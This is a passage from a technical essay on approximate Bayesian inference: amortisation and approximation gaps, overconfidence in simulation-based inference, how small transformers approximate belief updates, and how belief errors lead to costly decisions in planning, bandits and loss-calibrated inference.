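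The objection is weaker where a model makes a new prediction that could fail. The Bayesian sampler and its rival make different predictions about conditional probabilities, and in two experiments Zhu and colleagues found that the Bayesian sampler matched people's average judgments better. Which model better matched the spread of individual answers depended on the assumed number of samples. For anchoring, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) ran two experiments and found, as predicted, that people adjusted less when the penalty for taking time was high and more when the penalty for errors was high, whether or not they had generated the anchor themselves. This supports the idea that people trade time against accuracy, though other procedures that improve an estimate step by step would produce the same pattern.

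A model is also less flexible when the task fixes one of its settings. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* describes a sampling model of how people track a changing quantity. In this model, taking too few samples leads people to repeat their previous answer if the chain starts there, or to anchor on a starting point set by the experimenter. The experimental design determines which bias should appear, so the modeller cannot choose it afterwards. The objection mostly doesn't apply to a computer program, because an engineer can read the starting point and the number of samples from the code.

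Some results count against the psychological models. If fewer mental resources mean fewer steps, tired people should anchor more, but *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* found that grogginess after waking at night did not increase anchoring. In *Individual differences in the perception of probability*, Khaw, Stevens and Woodford (2021) found that people's estimates of a changing probability were accurate on average, but that some individuals skewed towards the middle and others towards the extremes. These biases persisted despite long experience. The Bayesian sampler's symmetric prior can explain only the bias towards the middle.

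## How trained networks shortcut inference

Variational fitting, message passing and sampling all start again with each new problem. In *amortised inference*, a designer trains a neural network in advance on many problems of the same kind. Training takes a lot of computation, but the network can then turn new evidence into an approximate posterior in a single pass. However, because the network uses the same weights for every problem, its answer to one depends on which others it was trained on.

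There are two common ways to train such a network. Let q(h | e) be the probability that it gives to hypothesis h after evidence e. The designer can adjust the weights to raise the average ELBO, which lowers reverse KL as in an ordinary variational fit. Alternatively, the designer can simulate problems by drawing a hypothesis from the prior and generating evidence from it, then reward the network for the probability it gives to that hypothesis. The average reward is

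E[log q(h | e)] = constant − E[KL(p(h | e) ‖ q(h | e))],

so this training minimises forward KL. A single posterior offers no such shortcut, but each simulated hypothesis is a draw from the exact posterior for its own evidence.

### Two gaps

A *variational autoencoder* trains two networks together. The decoder is a model of the data that turns a few dozen hidden variables into, for example, an image. The encoder performs amortised inference, usually by turning an image into a mean-field Gaussian over those variables. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, split the encoder's error in two. If q is its output for evidence e, and q* is the best member of the same family for that evidence, then

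log p(e) − L(q) = [log p(e) − L(q*)] + [L(q*) − L(q)].

The first bracket is the *approximation gap*, which comes from the restricted family. The second is the *amortisation gap*, which comes from using one network for every problem. To measure them, Cremer and colleagues fitted a separate Gaussian to each of 1,000 training images (100 for the hardest dataset) without using the encoder. They estimated log p(e) with a much longer sampling computation. The gaps below are in nats, the unit of natural logarithms.

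| Images | Approximation gap | Amortisation gap |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Clothing | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Photographs in eight colours | 14.75 | 37.47 |

On the harder images, most of the error came from sharing one network across images. A larger encoder reduced the amortisation gap for clothing images to 3.09. A more flexible family of distributions also helped, partly because its extra parameters made the network more capable. With a deliberately weak encoder, the flexible family cut the approximation gap from 1.9 to 0.8 and the amortisation gap from 43 to 13.

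Larger encoders can fit their training images too closely and do worse on new ones, so *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) recommends restricting the encoder's capacity. *Brain-like Variational Inference* (2024) describes another remedy, in which the network makes a first guess that is then improved separately for each problem. This uses up some of the computing time that amortisation saved.

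In some models, even an arbitrarily large encoder cannot close the gap. Suppose a network estimates the weather behind each reading of a faulty thermometer. Two identical readings can call for different beliefs if one comes in a run of cold days and the other in a run of warm ones, but a network given only the reading must produce the same estimate for both. In *Amortized Variational Inference*, Margossian and Blei (2023) prove that a network given one observation at a time can in general match separate fits only if each hidden variable directly affects just its own observation and the hidden variables are linked only through shared parameters. Giving the network neighbouring observations as well closes the gap in some time series, but they show that it does not in a *hidden Markov model*, where each hidden state depends on the one before.

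A network can also discard information needed for inference when it summarises the evidence. Suppose a line through the origin has a slope with a prior variance of 1, and measurements of the line have a noise variance of 0.1. Two measurements at positions −1 and 1 reduce the variance of the slope to 0.048, while two at position 0 leave it at 1. The average position is 0 in both cases, so a network that keeps only that average cannot distinguish them. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (Young, 2026) analyses networks that average features of their data in this way. In a one-dimensional case, the resulting gap shrinks roughly as 1/(8n) with n measurements, and adding averages of products of features makes it shrink as 1/n².

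Young identifies a more persistent error in the same networks. In the exact calculation they approximate, uncertainty depends on where the measurements are but not on the values measured. The networks combine both in one summary, so surprising values can wrongly change the reported uncertainty. Young's upper bound on this error does not fall to zero as data accumulate, though the error itself might. A network that learned to ignore the values when computing uncertainty would avoid the error, and Young recommends building networks to do this.

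### Why errors collect in rare problems

Training minimises a network's average loss, so errors on rare problems add little to it. Suppose a garage trains a small network to diagnose cars that will not start. For one pattern of symptoms, the probability of a flat battery is 0.2 in petrol cars and 0.9 in hybrids, and 99% of the cars are petrol. If the network is too small to take the type of car into account, the answer that minimises average forward KL is 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.207. This is nearly correct for petrol cars but far too low for hybrids, for which the divergence is 1.1 nats. Because hybrids are rare, the average divergence is only 0.011 nats. A larger network could separate the two cases, but it would have far fewer hybrids than petrol cars to learn from.

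Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Learning to Infer*, use this idea to explain both *base-rate neglect*, in which people give too little weight to prior probabilities, and the opposite error, *conservatism*, in which they give too little weight to new evidence. They propose that the brain has a trained network of limited capacity, which is most accurate on the kinds of problem it handles most often. If the prior has usually been more informative than the evidence, the network learns to rely on the prior and underreacts to evidence. If the evidence has usually been more informative, the network learns to neglect the prior.

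A simple model shows how this can happen. Bayes' rule adds the log-odds of the prior to those of the evidence, so the correct weight on each is 1. Suppose training minimises the mean squared error plus a penalty of c times the sum of the squared weights, representing limited capacity. If the two inputs are independent and average zero, the best weight on an input with variance v is v / (v + c). With c = 0.5, the weight is 0.89 for an input with variance 4 and 0.33 for one with variance 0.25. If the prior favours a hypothesis by 4 to 1 and the evidence opposes it by 4 to 1, the exact answer is 50%. The network outputs 68% if the prior had the higher variance in training, and 32% if the evidence did.

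In an experiment, Dasgupta and colleagues shifted people towards one error or the other by changing the mix of practice problems. This shift is a more specific prediction than the Bayesian sampler makes, because smoothing a small sample always pulls answers towards one half. The experiment is weaker evidence that people have an amortised inference network, because people who had only learned which piece of information to attend to might respond in the same way.

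### Overconfident answers from simulators

Scientists use amortised inference when they can simulate a process but cannot write down its likelihood, for example to estimate the masses of two merging black holes from a gravitational wave. Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, tested the main methods on seven problems from physics, biology and other fields, using between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations. They checked how often the regions to which a method assigned 95% probability (or any other percentage) contained the true parameters. Every method was overconfident on at least one problem, especially with few simulations.

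Some of these methods train by forward KL, which penalizes dropping plausible hypotheses. They can still be overconfident, because the penalty works as intended only on average over all possible problems. A flexible network trained on a thousand simulations can improve its training score by concentrating probability around the particular hypotheses that generated those simulations.

Hermans and colleagues found that amortised methods tended to be less overconfident than methods that approximate one posterior at a time, so amortisation was not the main cause of the overconfidence. Many of the latter methods work in rounds, running new simulations at parameter values where the current posterior is high. If an early round wrongly excludes a value, later rounds may never simulate it, just as a particle filter can lose a hypothesis and not recover it.

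Averaging the posteriors of five separately trained networks consistently made the credible regions more likely to contain the truth, though some averages were still overconfident. In 2022 Delaunoy and colleagues introduced *balanced neural ratio estimation*, which adds a training penalty that widens posteriors when simulations are scarce. Its posteriors were not overconfident on any problem they tested. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) defends the goal of avoiding overconfidence, arguing that perfect posteriors are unattainable and, as Filbry and colleagues also held, that wrongly discarding a hypothesis is the worse error in science. But a network that always returned the prior would pass a test for overconfidence, just as it would pass a test of calibration. These corrections also assume that the simulator is accurate.

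### A world model bent to suit the approximation

So far the model has been fixed and only the inference has been approximate. An agent that learns its world model through a variational bound can also get the model wrong. For model parameters θ, the bound is

F(θ) = log p(data | θ) − KL(q ‖ posterior under θ).

Learning should find the parameters θ that make the data most probable. Variational learning instead maximises F, the log-likelihood minus the KL divergence between the approximate and true posteriors, so it also favours parameters whose posteriors are easy to approximate. If this divergence varies with θ, the parameters that maximise F can differ from those that maximise the likelihood.

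Turner and Sahani (2011), in *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time series models*, show how large the effect can be in models of quantities that change over time. Suppose a hidden quantity keeps a fraction λ of its value at each step and gains random noise with variance σ². If the observations carry no information about it, its exact variance is σ² / (1 − λ²), but a mean-field fit gives σ² / (1 + λ²). With the exact variance fixed at 1, the mean-field variance is 0.105 when λ is 0.9 and 0.010 when λ is 0.99, so the fitted distribution narrows as its error grows.

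This error then distorts learning. An earlier version of the work, published under the same title by Turner, Berkes and Sahani (2008), gives exact formulas for a small example. Two hidden quantities change independently over two time steps, and each observation is their sum plus noise. The true λ is 0.9. With unlimited data and the other parameters known, the exact likelihood peaks at 0.9, but the mean-field bound peaks at about 0.735. A larger λ makes successive values depend more strongly on each other, and mean-field cannot represent this dependence, so the bound is biased towards a smaller λ. As a result, the effect of a disturbance falls to 37% of its initial size in 3.2 steps in the learned model, compared with about 9.5 in the true model. More data does not help because both terms of the bound grow in proportion to the number of observations.

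A closer approximation does not always reduce the bias, because the bias depends on how the gap changes with the parameters. When Turner and colleagues learned the variance of the observation noise instead, ignoring only the correlations between the two quantities gave an overestimate, and ignoring only the correlations over time gave an underestimate. The mean-field approximation ignores both and has the loosest bound of the three, but for some settings it gave the best estimate because the two biases partly cancelled.

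Cremer and colleagues found a similar effect in variational autoencoders, where the decoder adapts to the approximation used in training. They trained one model of handwritten digits with a mean-field Gaussian encoder and another with a more flexible encoder, then fitted the best mean-field Gaussian to each model's posteriors. The approximation gap was 1.4 nats in the first model and 24.6 in the second, because the first decoder had learned hidden variables whose posteriors a mean-field Gaussian could fit. In a separate comparison, the gap was 3.9 nats for a decoder with no hidden layers and 1.6 for one with four, so a more flexible decoder can adapt further.

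A small approximation gap therefore does not show that an agent's beliefs are sound. The agent may infer almost perfectly within a model that training has distorted, in which case its approximation error has become misspecification. The distortion did little harm to the first of the two models of digits as a description of the data, since both gave the images similar probabilities even though their hidden variables had different structures. It would do more harm in Turner and Sahani's example, where the learned model would make worse forecasts because it underestimates how long the past matters.

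### How small transformers update beliefs

The encoders above output posteriors because their designers train them to. Language models learn only to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, but predicting well can require beliefs about whatever generated the text. Most language models are *transformers*, in which each layer uses *attention* to gather information from earlier tokens and then an *MLP* to process the result separately at each position.

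In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) trained one-layer transformers on sequences from a hidden Markov model with three states and three symbols. Each state tends to produce its own symbol. An ideal predictor would track the probability of each state, and since the three probabilities sum to one, every belief is a point in a triangle. Plotting the exact beliefs after all possible sequences produces a fractal pattern, the *belief-state geometry* of the process. Adam Shai and colleagues had earlier found such patterns in the internal activity of transformers.

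Bayes' rule updates beliefs one token at a time, each update starting from the last. Attention instead handles all the earlier tokens in parallel. Piotrowski and colleagues found that it approximates

belief = π + Σ [Pr(state now | token s) − π],

where π is the belief before any tokens and the sum runs over the tokens so far. Each token adds the correction that would be right if it were the only one.

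Adding the corrections from each piece of evidence can give too high a probability. If two independent pieces would each raise it from 0.5 to 0.8, the sum is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.1, which is not a probability. Bayes' rule multiplies odds of 4 to 1 by 4 to 1, which gives 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. For an unlikely hypothesis, addition can give too low a probability. If each piece would raise it from 0.01 to 0.1, the sum is 0.19, while the exact answer is 0.55. An agent that stopped at this stage would be overconfident about likely hypotheses and slow to recognize a rare one from several signs.

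The error is smaller in the process the transformers learned, because states change and older tokens count for less. In one version, each state produces its own symbol 60% of the time and persists from one step to the next 70% of the time. After ten identical symbols, the formula gives the matching state a probability of 92%, while the exact probability is 82%. The MLP then adjusts the pattern to closely match the exact beliefs before the network makes its prediction.

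The design of attention can also cause an error that remains in the output. If states tend to change at every step, a symbol from one step ago is evidence against its state being the current one, and a symbol from two steps ago is evidence for it. The weights in an attention unit, or *head*, cannot be negative, so a single head cannot reproduce these alternating signs. Piotrowski and colleagues found that transformers with one head formed an incomplete version of the belief pattern and predicted worse, and that adding a second head fixed the problem.

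### Counting evidence about a hidden cause

In September 2026, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) reported a different division of labour in even smaller transformers, in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*. They trained 45 networks of 4,051 parameters each on groups of three tokens. One token stood for a cause and the other two for its effects, each of which matched the cause with a fixed probability. The tokens came in random order, so when both effects came first, the network had to infer the cause from them. The groups used three separate vocabularies, in which the probability of a match was 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Training left this inference out of one vocabulary to test whether the networks could carry it over from the other two.

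With a match probability of 0.8, one effect should give the cause a probability of 80%. Two agreeing effects should double the log-odds, which gives 94%. But attention in these networks averaged the two tokens instead of adding them, so the internal belief was about the same after two agreeing effects as after one, and it reflected only the direction of the evidence.

The final normalisation step supplied most of the belief's missing strength. The networks represented the three variables by vectors that summed to zero, so the average of any two was half as long as the third and pointed the opposite way. A network's total activity therefore shrank once it had seen two variables. Normalisation divides by the size of that activity, and dividing by a smaller number made the belief stronger.

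The networks did much better than a random baseline on the inference missing from training, but their error there was about ten times their overall average. Their log-odds were about right after one effect and too low after two, because activity shrank only 67% as much as in the familiar vocabularies. For example, if normalisation multiplied the log-odds by 1.5 instead of 2, a belief that should be 94% would be 89%. The networks were therefore conservative on an untrained case, but this came from several small misalignments inside them, not from a learned reliance on the prior.

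Mohammadpour and Franke also changed the networks' internal belief directly. The predictions for the cause and the unseen effect then shifted together, approximately as Bayes' rule requires. This is stronger evidence that the networks use the belief than a matching pattern in their activity would be.

The two studies show that transformers can learn close approximations to Bayesian inference, and that they can answer accurately even when an intermediate belief is crude. Attention overcounted agreeing tokens in one study and undercounted them in the other, so the studies do not establish a typical direction of error. In both, later steps corrected most of the miscount. Mohammadpour and Franke say that their results do not transfer directly to large models. Large models have many layers that can correct early errors, and nobody can compute exact posteriors for the processes that generate natural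 text. The argument about rare problems is more likely to carry over, because it assumes only that a model has limited capacity or data and is trained for average performance. Testing it in large language models requires comparing their answers with exact calculations on problems small enough to solve.

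## How an error in belief becomes an error in choice

An error in a belief does harm only if it changes what the agent does, which depends on the stakes as well as on the error. In the car example, the exact probability of a flat battery is two in three, or about 67%. If fetching jump leads is worthwhile whenever the probability is above 50%, a driver who believes it is 95% will still make the right choice. If fetching them were worthwhile only above 80%, the same overconfidence would lead the driver to fetch them when it wasn't worthwhile.

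### The most that a wrong belief can cost

Let u(a, h) be the utility of action a if hypothesis h is true. An agent with approximate belief q takes the action a_q that looks best under q, while a_p is the best action under the exact posterior p. Let d(h) = u(a_p, h) − u(a_q, h) be the advantage of the better action. The agent's *regret*, the reward it loses by not taking the best action, is the average of d under p. The agent preferred a_q, so the average of d under q is zero or less, and

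regret = E_p[d] ≤ E_p[d] − E_q[d] ≤ D × TV(p, q),

where TV is the total variation distance and D is the gap between the largest and smallest values of d. The last step holds because moving a share of probability from some hypotheses to others changes an average by at most D times that share. If all utilities lie within a range R, then D is at most 2R, so the regret is at most 2R × TV(p, q).

Most methods control a KL divergence instead of total variation (TV). *Pinsker's inequality* shows that TV is at most √(KL/2) for either direction of KL, so the regret is at most D√(KL/2). Guaranteeing a regret below 1 with this bound requires a divergence below 2/D², which is 0.02 when D is 10 and two trillionths when D is a million.

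Rare disasters show why a small KL gives so little protection against bad choices. Suppose a disaster has a probability of 0.001 and would cost a million, and a precaution that costs 100 would prevent it. An approximation puts the probability at 0.00001. Its reverse KL is 0.0009 and its forward KL is 0.0036, both less than a hundredth of the 0.69 nats from dropping one of the hiker's two paths. Yet the agent refuses the precaution because it expects to lose only 10 without it, when the true expected loss is 1,000. Its regret is 900, close to the upper bound of 990 given by the total variation distance. KL does not depend on utility, so minimising it gives this thousandth of probability no extra weight for the size of the possible loss.

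### Two rivers that rise together

When risks are correlated, mean-field beliefs are wrong in a regular pattern. For example, suppose two rivers meet above a town. Tomorrow's levels relative to normal, x₁ and x₂, each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9 because the same rain feeds both rivers. The town floods if x₁ + x₂ exceeds 2, and a mill on a canal between the rivers floods if x₁ − x₂ exceeds 1. The mean-field fit treats the levels as independent and gives each a variance of 0.19.

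The exact variance of the sum is 2 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8, and that of the difference is 2 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2. The mean-field fit gives both a variance of 0.38.

| Belief | Chance that the town floods | Chance that the mill floods |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 15% | 1.3% |
| Mean-field, reverse KL | 0.06% | 5.2% |
| Independent fit, forward KL | 7.9% | 24% |

A barrier that costs 1 would save the town from a loss of 100. The true expected loss is about 15, but the mean-field agent estimates it at 0.06 and so doesn't buy the barrier, for an average net loss of 14. A gate that costs 3 would save the mill from a loss of 100. The true expected loss is 1.3, but the agent estimates it at 5.2 and so buys the gate, wasting 1.7 on average. Anyone who knew that the rivers rise together and that the agent ignores correlations could have predicted both mistakes.

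A fit that minimises forward KL keeps the correct variance for each river. The agent therefore buys the barrier, but it would also pay up to 24 for the gate.

### The optimiser's curse

Even errors that average out to zero for every action cause trouble once an agent picks the action that looks best. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that such an agent should expect disappointment. Let μ_i be the true value of option i and V_i an unbiased estimate of it. Let option s have the highest estimate and option b the highest true value. Then

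V_s − μ_s ≥ V_s − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b.

The first step holds because no option is truly better than b, and the second because no estimate is higher than V_s. The right-hand side averages zero, so the average overestimate of the chosen option on the left cannot be negative. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives this proof and the original examples. If the options are equally good and their estimates have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1, the chosen option is overestimated by 0.85 on average when there are three options and by 1.54 when there are ten.

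The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options' true values differ. With three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the agent picks the best one 73% of the time. Smith and Winkler (2006) reported an average overestimate of 0.22 in this case, but they later found an error in their simulation and corrected the figure to 0.54 (Smith and Winkler, 2007).

An agent that chooses among ten equally good actions will be disappointed if it overestimates the one it picks, but it incurs no regret because the others were no better. It does incur regret if doing nothing would have been better. Suppose each of ten ventures is truly worth −1, doing nothing is worth 0, and the agent's estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1. A single venture then looks profitable 16% of the time, but at least one of the ten does so 82% of the time. With a hundred ventures, at least one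 almost always looks profitable, so the agent almost always chooses a losing venture.

An error distorts a choice less when it affects all the options than when it differs between them. If every plan for developing an oil field relies on the same estimate of the oil in the ground, a mistake in that estimate raises or lowers the estimated value of all the plans together. Small samples produce errors that differ between options. If an agent draws 100 samples for each of ten actions like the earlier one with a rare loss of 1,000, there is a 99% chance that at least one action's samples will contain no loss.

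Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and apply Bayes' rule. If true values have a prior mean m and variance τ², and estimates have error variance σ², the revised estimate is

m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] (V − m).

Choosing by each option's expected true value, given the estimates, introduces no further bias. If an agent knows that ventures of a certain kind have an average value of −1 with a variance of 1, then one that looks worth 0.54 has an expected value of about −0.23, and the agent declines it.

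The revision can also change which option ranks first. A reader's comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of coins. One is accurately labeled 50. The other nine each hold 45 coins, but their labels can be off by up to 19 in either direction, and the highest reads 60. Someone who trusts the labels takes the box marked 60 and gets 45 coins instead of 50.

An exact Bayesian with the right prior therefore avoids the curse. Ben-Haim questions where that prior would come from, as do several commenters on the essay. A bounded agent also needs to know σ, the size of its own errors, to make the correction. If its method understates its uncertainty, it will correct too little.

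### Planners that find the flaws in their models

A planner that searches a learned world model compares thousands of options instead of ten. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines such planners for simulated robots. The world model predicts what the robot's camera will show after a sequence of actions, and the *cost* of the sequence is the distance between this prediction and an image of the goal. To push a T-shaped block into place, the planner evaluates 9,000 sequences per plan, repeatedly drawing new ones near the best so far.

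The predicted cost of a candidate action a is c(a) = c_real(a) + ε(a), where c_real(a) is the cost of the real outcome and ε(a) is the model's error. If the errors are independent Gaussians with standard deviation σ and the N candidates have similar real costs, the candidate with the lowest predicted cost looks better than it is by about σ√(2 ln N), which is 4.3σ for 9,000 candidates. This formula is somewhat high, giving 2.1σ for ten candidates when the exact figure is 1.54σ. The problem worsens if σ varies between candidates. A model predicts well near its training data and badly away from it, so the largest underestimates of cost tend to be for candidates unlike that data, and a thorough search is more likely to find them.

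This happened in two of the four environments. On Metaworld, a set of tasks for a robot arm, the cost separated successes from failures with a score of 0.94 when Jia and colleagues applied it to real outcomes, but 0.54 when they applied it to the model's predictions. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In one task, the model predicted that the chosen plan would open a door, but the door stayed half open. Without the model, the planner solved 127 of 168 new tasks by averaging the 30 most similar stretches of recorded demonstrations and executing the result. It solved at most 87 when the model chose among demonstrations.

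In the other two environments, most failures were failures of search, not prediction. When one planner failed at pushing the block, the model usually scored a known solution above every sequence the planner had tried (29 of 34 failures), so the planner had missed it. A search four times larger improved real outcomes only in these environments, and the improvement was clear for only one of the two models. Reducing the numerical precision of the block-pushing models turned their search failures into prediction failures. More computing power for search therefore improves real outcomes when the model's errors are small compared with the real differences between plans, but mostly improves the predicted outcome when they are large.

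A planner's optimism can have causes other than search. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) reports that every planner tested overestimated its reward, by 2.05 to 2.19 at the shortest planning horizon. A planner that combined random sampling with following the model's gradients showed no sign of exploiting the model's errors more than one that only sampled at random, though following gradients might have been expected to have that effect. Some of the optimism came from the training of the value estimates, which favoured high outcomes.

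### Thompson sampling with the wrong beliefs

An agent that acts repeatedly may learn from its mistakes. In a *bandit problem*, an agent repeatedly chooses among several actions, called arms after the levers of slot machines, and sees only the reward of the arm it chose. Its *regret* over T rounds is T times the average reward of the best arm, minus the agent's expected total reward. If regret grows in proportion to T (*linear* regret), the agent keeps making mistakes at a steady rate. If it grows more slowly (*sub-linear* regret), the average loss per round falls to zero.

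*Thompson sampling* draws one set of arm values from the posterior in each round, plays the arm that is best in that draw, and updates on the reward. The agent tries many arms while it is uncertain and settles on the best one once it has learned which that is. With exact posteriors, its regret over T rounds grows no faster than about √T under standard conditions. In *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019) studied what happens when the agent samples from an approximation that always stays within some fixed α-divergence of the exact posterior.

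Their example has two arms with average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5 and a reward noise of 0.2. The prior favours the wrong arm, with a mean of 0.1 for the better arm and 0.9 for the worse one, and a standard deviation of 0.5 for each. One approximation multiplies every posterior standard deviation by 4.5, and the other multiplies it by 0.3. Over 100 rounds, averaged across 1,000 simulations, both approximations had higher regret than exact sampling.

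An agent with the narrow belief explores too little. In the first round, it has about a one in 12,000 chance of trying the better arm, compared with 13% under exact sampling. Once the agent has learned that the worse arm pays 0.5, these chances rise to 0.4% and 21%. At 0.4%, it would take about 260 rounds on average to try the better arm once. An agent with the wide belief explores too much. After 50 plays of each arm, it still picks the worse one about 29% of the time, compared with less than 1% for exact sampling.

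Both agents would eventually settle on the better arm, because both beliefs narrow around the truth as data accumulate. Phan and colleagues prove that agents using other approximations never do, however small the permitted divergence.

Over-exploration can persist for any α above 0. This includes forward KL, which increases little when the approximation puts probability on something the posterior has ruled out. The proof constructs an approximation by dividing the exact posterior's density by a number r > 1 wherever the better arm is ahead and moving the freed probability to where the worse arm is ahead. The agent then plays the worse arm in at least a share 1 − 1/r of rounds, while forward KL never exceeds ln r. With forward KL no higher than 0.1, the agent can therefore play the worse arm in 9.5% of rounds forever.

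Under-exploration can persist for any α below 1, which includes reverse KL. The approximation removes every possibility in which the better arm is ahead, so the agent always plays the worse one. This can continue if the worse arm's rewards give no information about which arm is better. A commuter who always takes the main road learns how busy it is, but may learn nothing about whether a detour would save time. In that case, the probability that the main road is faster stays at its prior value, z, and the reverse KL stays at ln(1/z). When z is 0.9, this is only 0.105 nats, yet a commuter for whom the detour is faster loses the full saving every day. The approximation keeps the agent from gathering the evidence that would reveal the error.

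### What forced exploration can repair

A little random experimentation fixes under-exploration when α is 0 or less. In round t, the agent plays a random arm with probability p_t and otherwise follows its approximation. p_t must shrink to zero, but slowly enough that its sum over all rounds is infinite. With p_t = 1/t, the agent makes only about 14 random plays in a million rounds. Phan and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions about the prior and the rewards, regret is then sub-linear for any fixed limit on the divergence.

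The random plays ensure that the agent tries every arm infinitely often, so the exact posterior concentrates on the best one. Reverse KL heavily penalises an approximation that still favours another arm, so keeping the divergence bounded forces the approximation to follow the posterior, though this may take a long time. With the divergence limited to 1.5 nats, an agent using the approximation can still choose the wrong arm 14% of the time when the exact posterior gives that arm one chance in a million of being best, and 6% of the time at one in a trillion.

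Forced exploration does not correct persistent over-exploration, because the agent already has the data it needs. The exact posterior may put almost all its probability on the best arm, but the agent chooses using an approximation that does not reflect this.

Phan and colleagues' simulations show the same difference. When they used exact Thompson sampling to gather the data and the approximation only to choose, regret fell sharply under the narrow belief but barely changed under the wide one. In a test with 50 arms and 3,000 rounds, mean-field inference behaved like the narrow belief, and forced exploration reduced its regret. Mean-field inference can also cause too much exploration. It would do so with two arms whose values have a correlation of 0.9, because the choice depends on the difference between the arms' values, and mean-field inference overstates the variance of that difference.

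Bounding both forward and reverse KL rules out both permanent failures. *Generalized Bayesian Upper Confidence Bound with Approximate Inference for Bandit Problems* (Huang, Lam and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a different algorithm. In each round, the algorithm uses a high quantile of the agent's belief about each arm as an optimistic estimate of its value, then plays the arm with the highest estimate. The standard version uses roughly the quantile 1 − 1/t in round t. Approximation distorts such extreme quantiles, so Huang and colleagues use roughly 1 − 1/√t instead. If forward and reverse KL both stay below some constant for every arm, regret over T rounds on arms with yes-or-no rewards grows no faster than √T (log T)^c, with c at least 5. If only forward KL is bounded, regret can still grow linearly, both for this algorithm and for Thompson sampling.

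With c = 5, the theorem guarantees nothing until T reaches about three quadrillion rounds, because until then its bound, √T (log T)^c, is larger than T. In the experiments, Huang and colleagues dropped the logarithmic factor, and the algorithm did better than its rivals.

Phan and colleagues' lemmas imply a similar result for Thompson sampling. If the agent neglected an arm, its posterior would stay uncertain about that arm, and bounded forward KL would then make the agent keep trying it. Every arm would therefore receive enough plays without forced exploration, and bounded reverse KL would make the agent choose worse arms less and less often as the posterior ruled them out. An ordinary variational fit does not guarantee this, because it minimises one direction of KL and can leave the other infinite.

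### Fitting the belief to the decision

If KL disregards the stakes, an obvious response is to choose the approximation with the decision in view. Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani (2011), in *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian*, proposed measuring an approximation by the regret it causes:

d_L(p‖q) = R_p(a_q) − R_p(a_p),

where R_p(a) is the expected loss of action a under the exact posterior. Forward KL is a special case, in which the "action" is to announce a probability distribution and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. For any other decision, the approximation with the smallest KL may not be the one that leads to the best action.

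They illustrate this with a nuclear power plant whose operator must decide whether to shut it down. The posterior for the plant's temperature has two peaks, one at 300 degrees with 95% of the probability and one at 350 with 5%, each with a standard deviation of 5. The plant melts down above 350 degrees. A meltdown carries a loss of 1,000 and a shutdown a loss of 1. The chance of a meltdown is 2.5%, so the operator should shut the plant down. The Gaussian that minimises reverse KL covers only the main peak and gives a meltdown almost no probability. The one that minimises forward KL has a standard deviation of 12 and gives a meltdown a probability of 0.004%. An operator using either approximation would keep the plant running. A Gaussian centred on 300 with a standard deviation of 25 describes the temperature poorly, but it gives a meltdown a probability of 2.3%, so an operator using it would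 correctly shut the plant down.

Nobody can minimise d_L directly without the exact posterior, so Lacoste-Julien and colleagues devised an algorithm that alternates between two steps:

1. Holding the decision a fixed, fit q by reverse KL to a reweighted posterior proportional to p(h) × [M − L(h, a)], where L is the loss and M is a constant larger than any loss.
2. Holding q fixed, choose the decision that maximises the average of log [M − L(h, a)] under q.

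Each step raises a lower bound on the logarithm of the decision's expected utility under the exact posterior. The bound follows from Jensen's inequality, as the ELBO does. As M grows, the stakes have less influence and the method approaches ordinary variational inference.

The algorithm can still fail on the power plant, because a fit that uses the loss can still miss the hot peak. If the current decision is to keep running, the first step gives less weight to temperatures at which running would be disastrous, so q moves even further from the hot peak. If the current decision is to shut down, the loss is the same at every temperature, so the reweighting has no effect. The best single Gaussian then covers only the main peak, and the second step switches the plant back on.

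Calibration produced only modest gains in the original experiments. On 100 small artificial classification problems, Lacoste-Julien and colleagues scored each method from 0 (the best possible decisions) to 1 (always the opposite). Calibration improved a standard approximation's score from 0.0099 to 0.0084 when the two kinds of error had moderately unequal costs, but only from 0.1891 to 0.1890 when the costs were most unequal. *Expectation propagation*, a method that aims to minimize forward KL and ignores the loss, scored 0.0011 and 0.0033 on the same problems. Using this better general-purpose approximation improved decisions much more than calibrating the worse one did.

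*Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making* (2022) later combined the two ideas, and *Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities* (2019) extended calibration beyond choices among a few categories. Jaiswal and Honnappa prove in *Asymptotic Consistency of Loss-Calibrated Variational Bayes* (2019) that calibrated and ordinary variational inference both converge on the right decisions as data accumulate. The benefit of calibration should therefore be greatest when data are scarce.

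Calibration also ties the belief to one set of stakes. An exact posterior can be used for any decision, so an agent can compute it before knowing what it will have to decide. In the power-plant example, any approximation that gives a meltdown more than 0.1% leads to the right choice, so a belief of 50% is perfect by d_L. If a hospital then comes to depend on the plant and a shutdown costs 100, the operator should keep running, because the expected loss from a meltdown is only 25. An operator who still believed 50% would shut the plant down and lose 75 more on average than by running it, because of an error the operator had no reason to look for when making the first decision.

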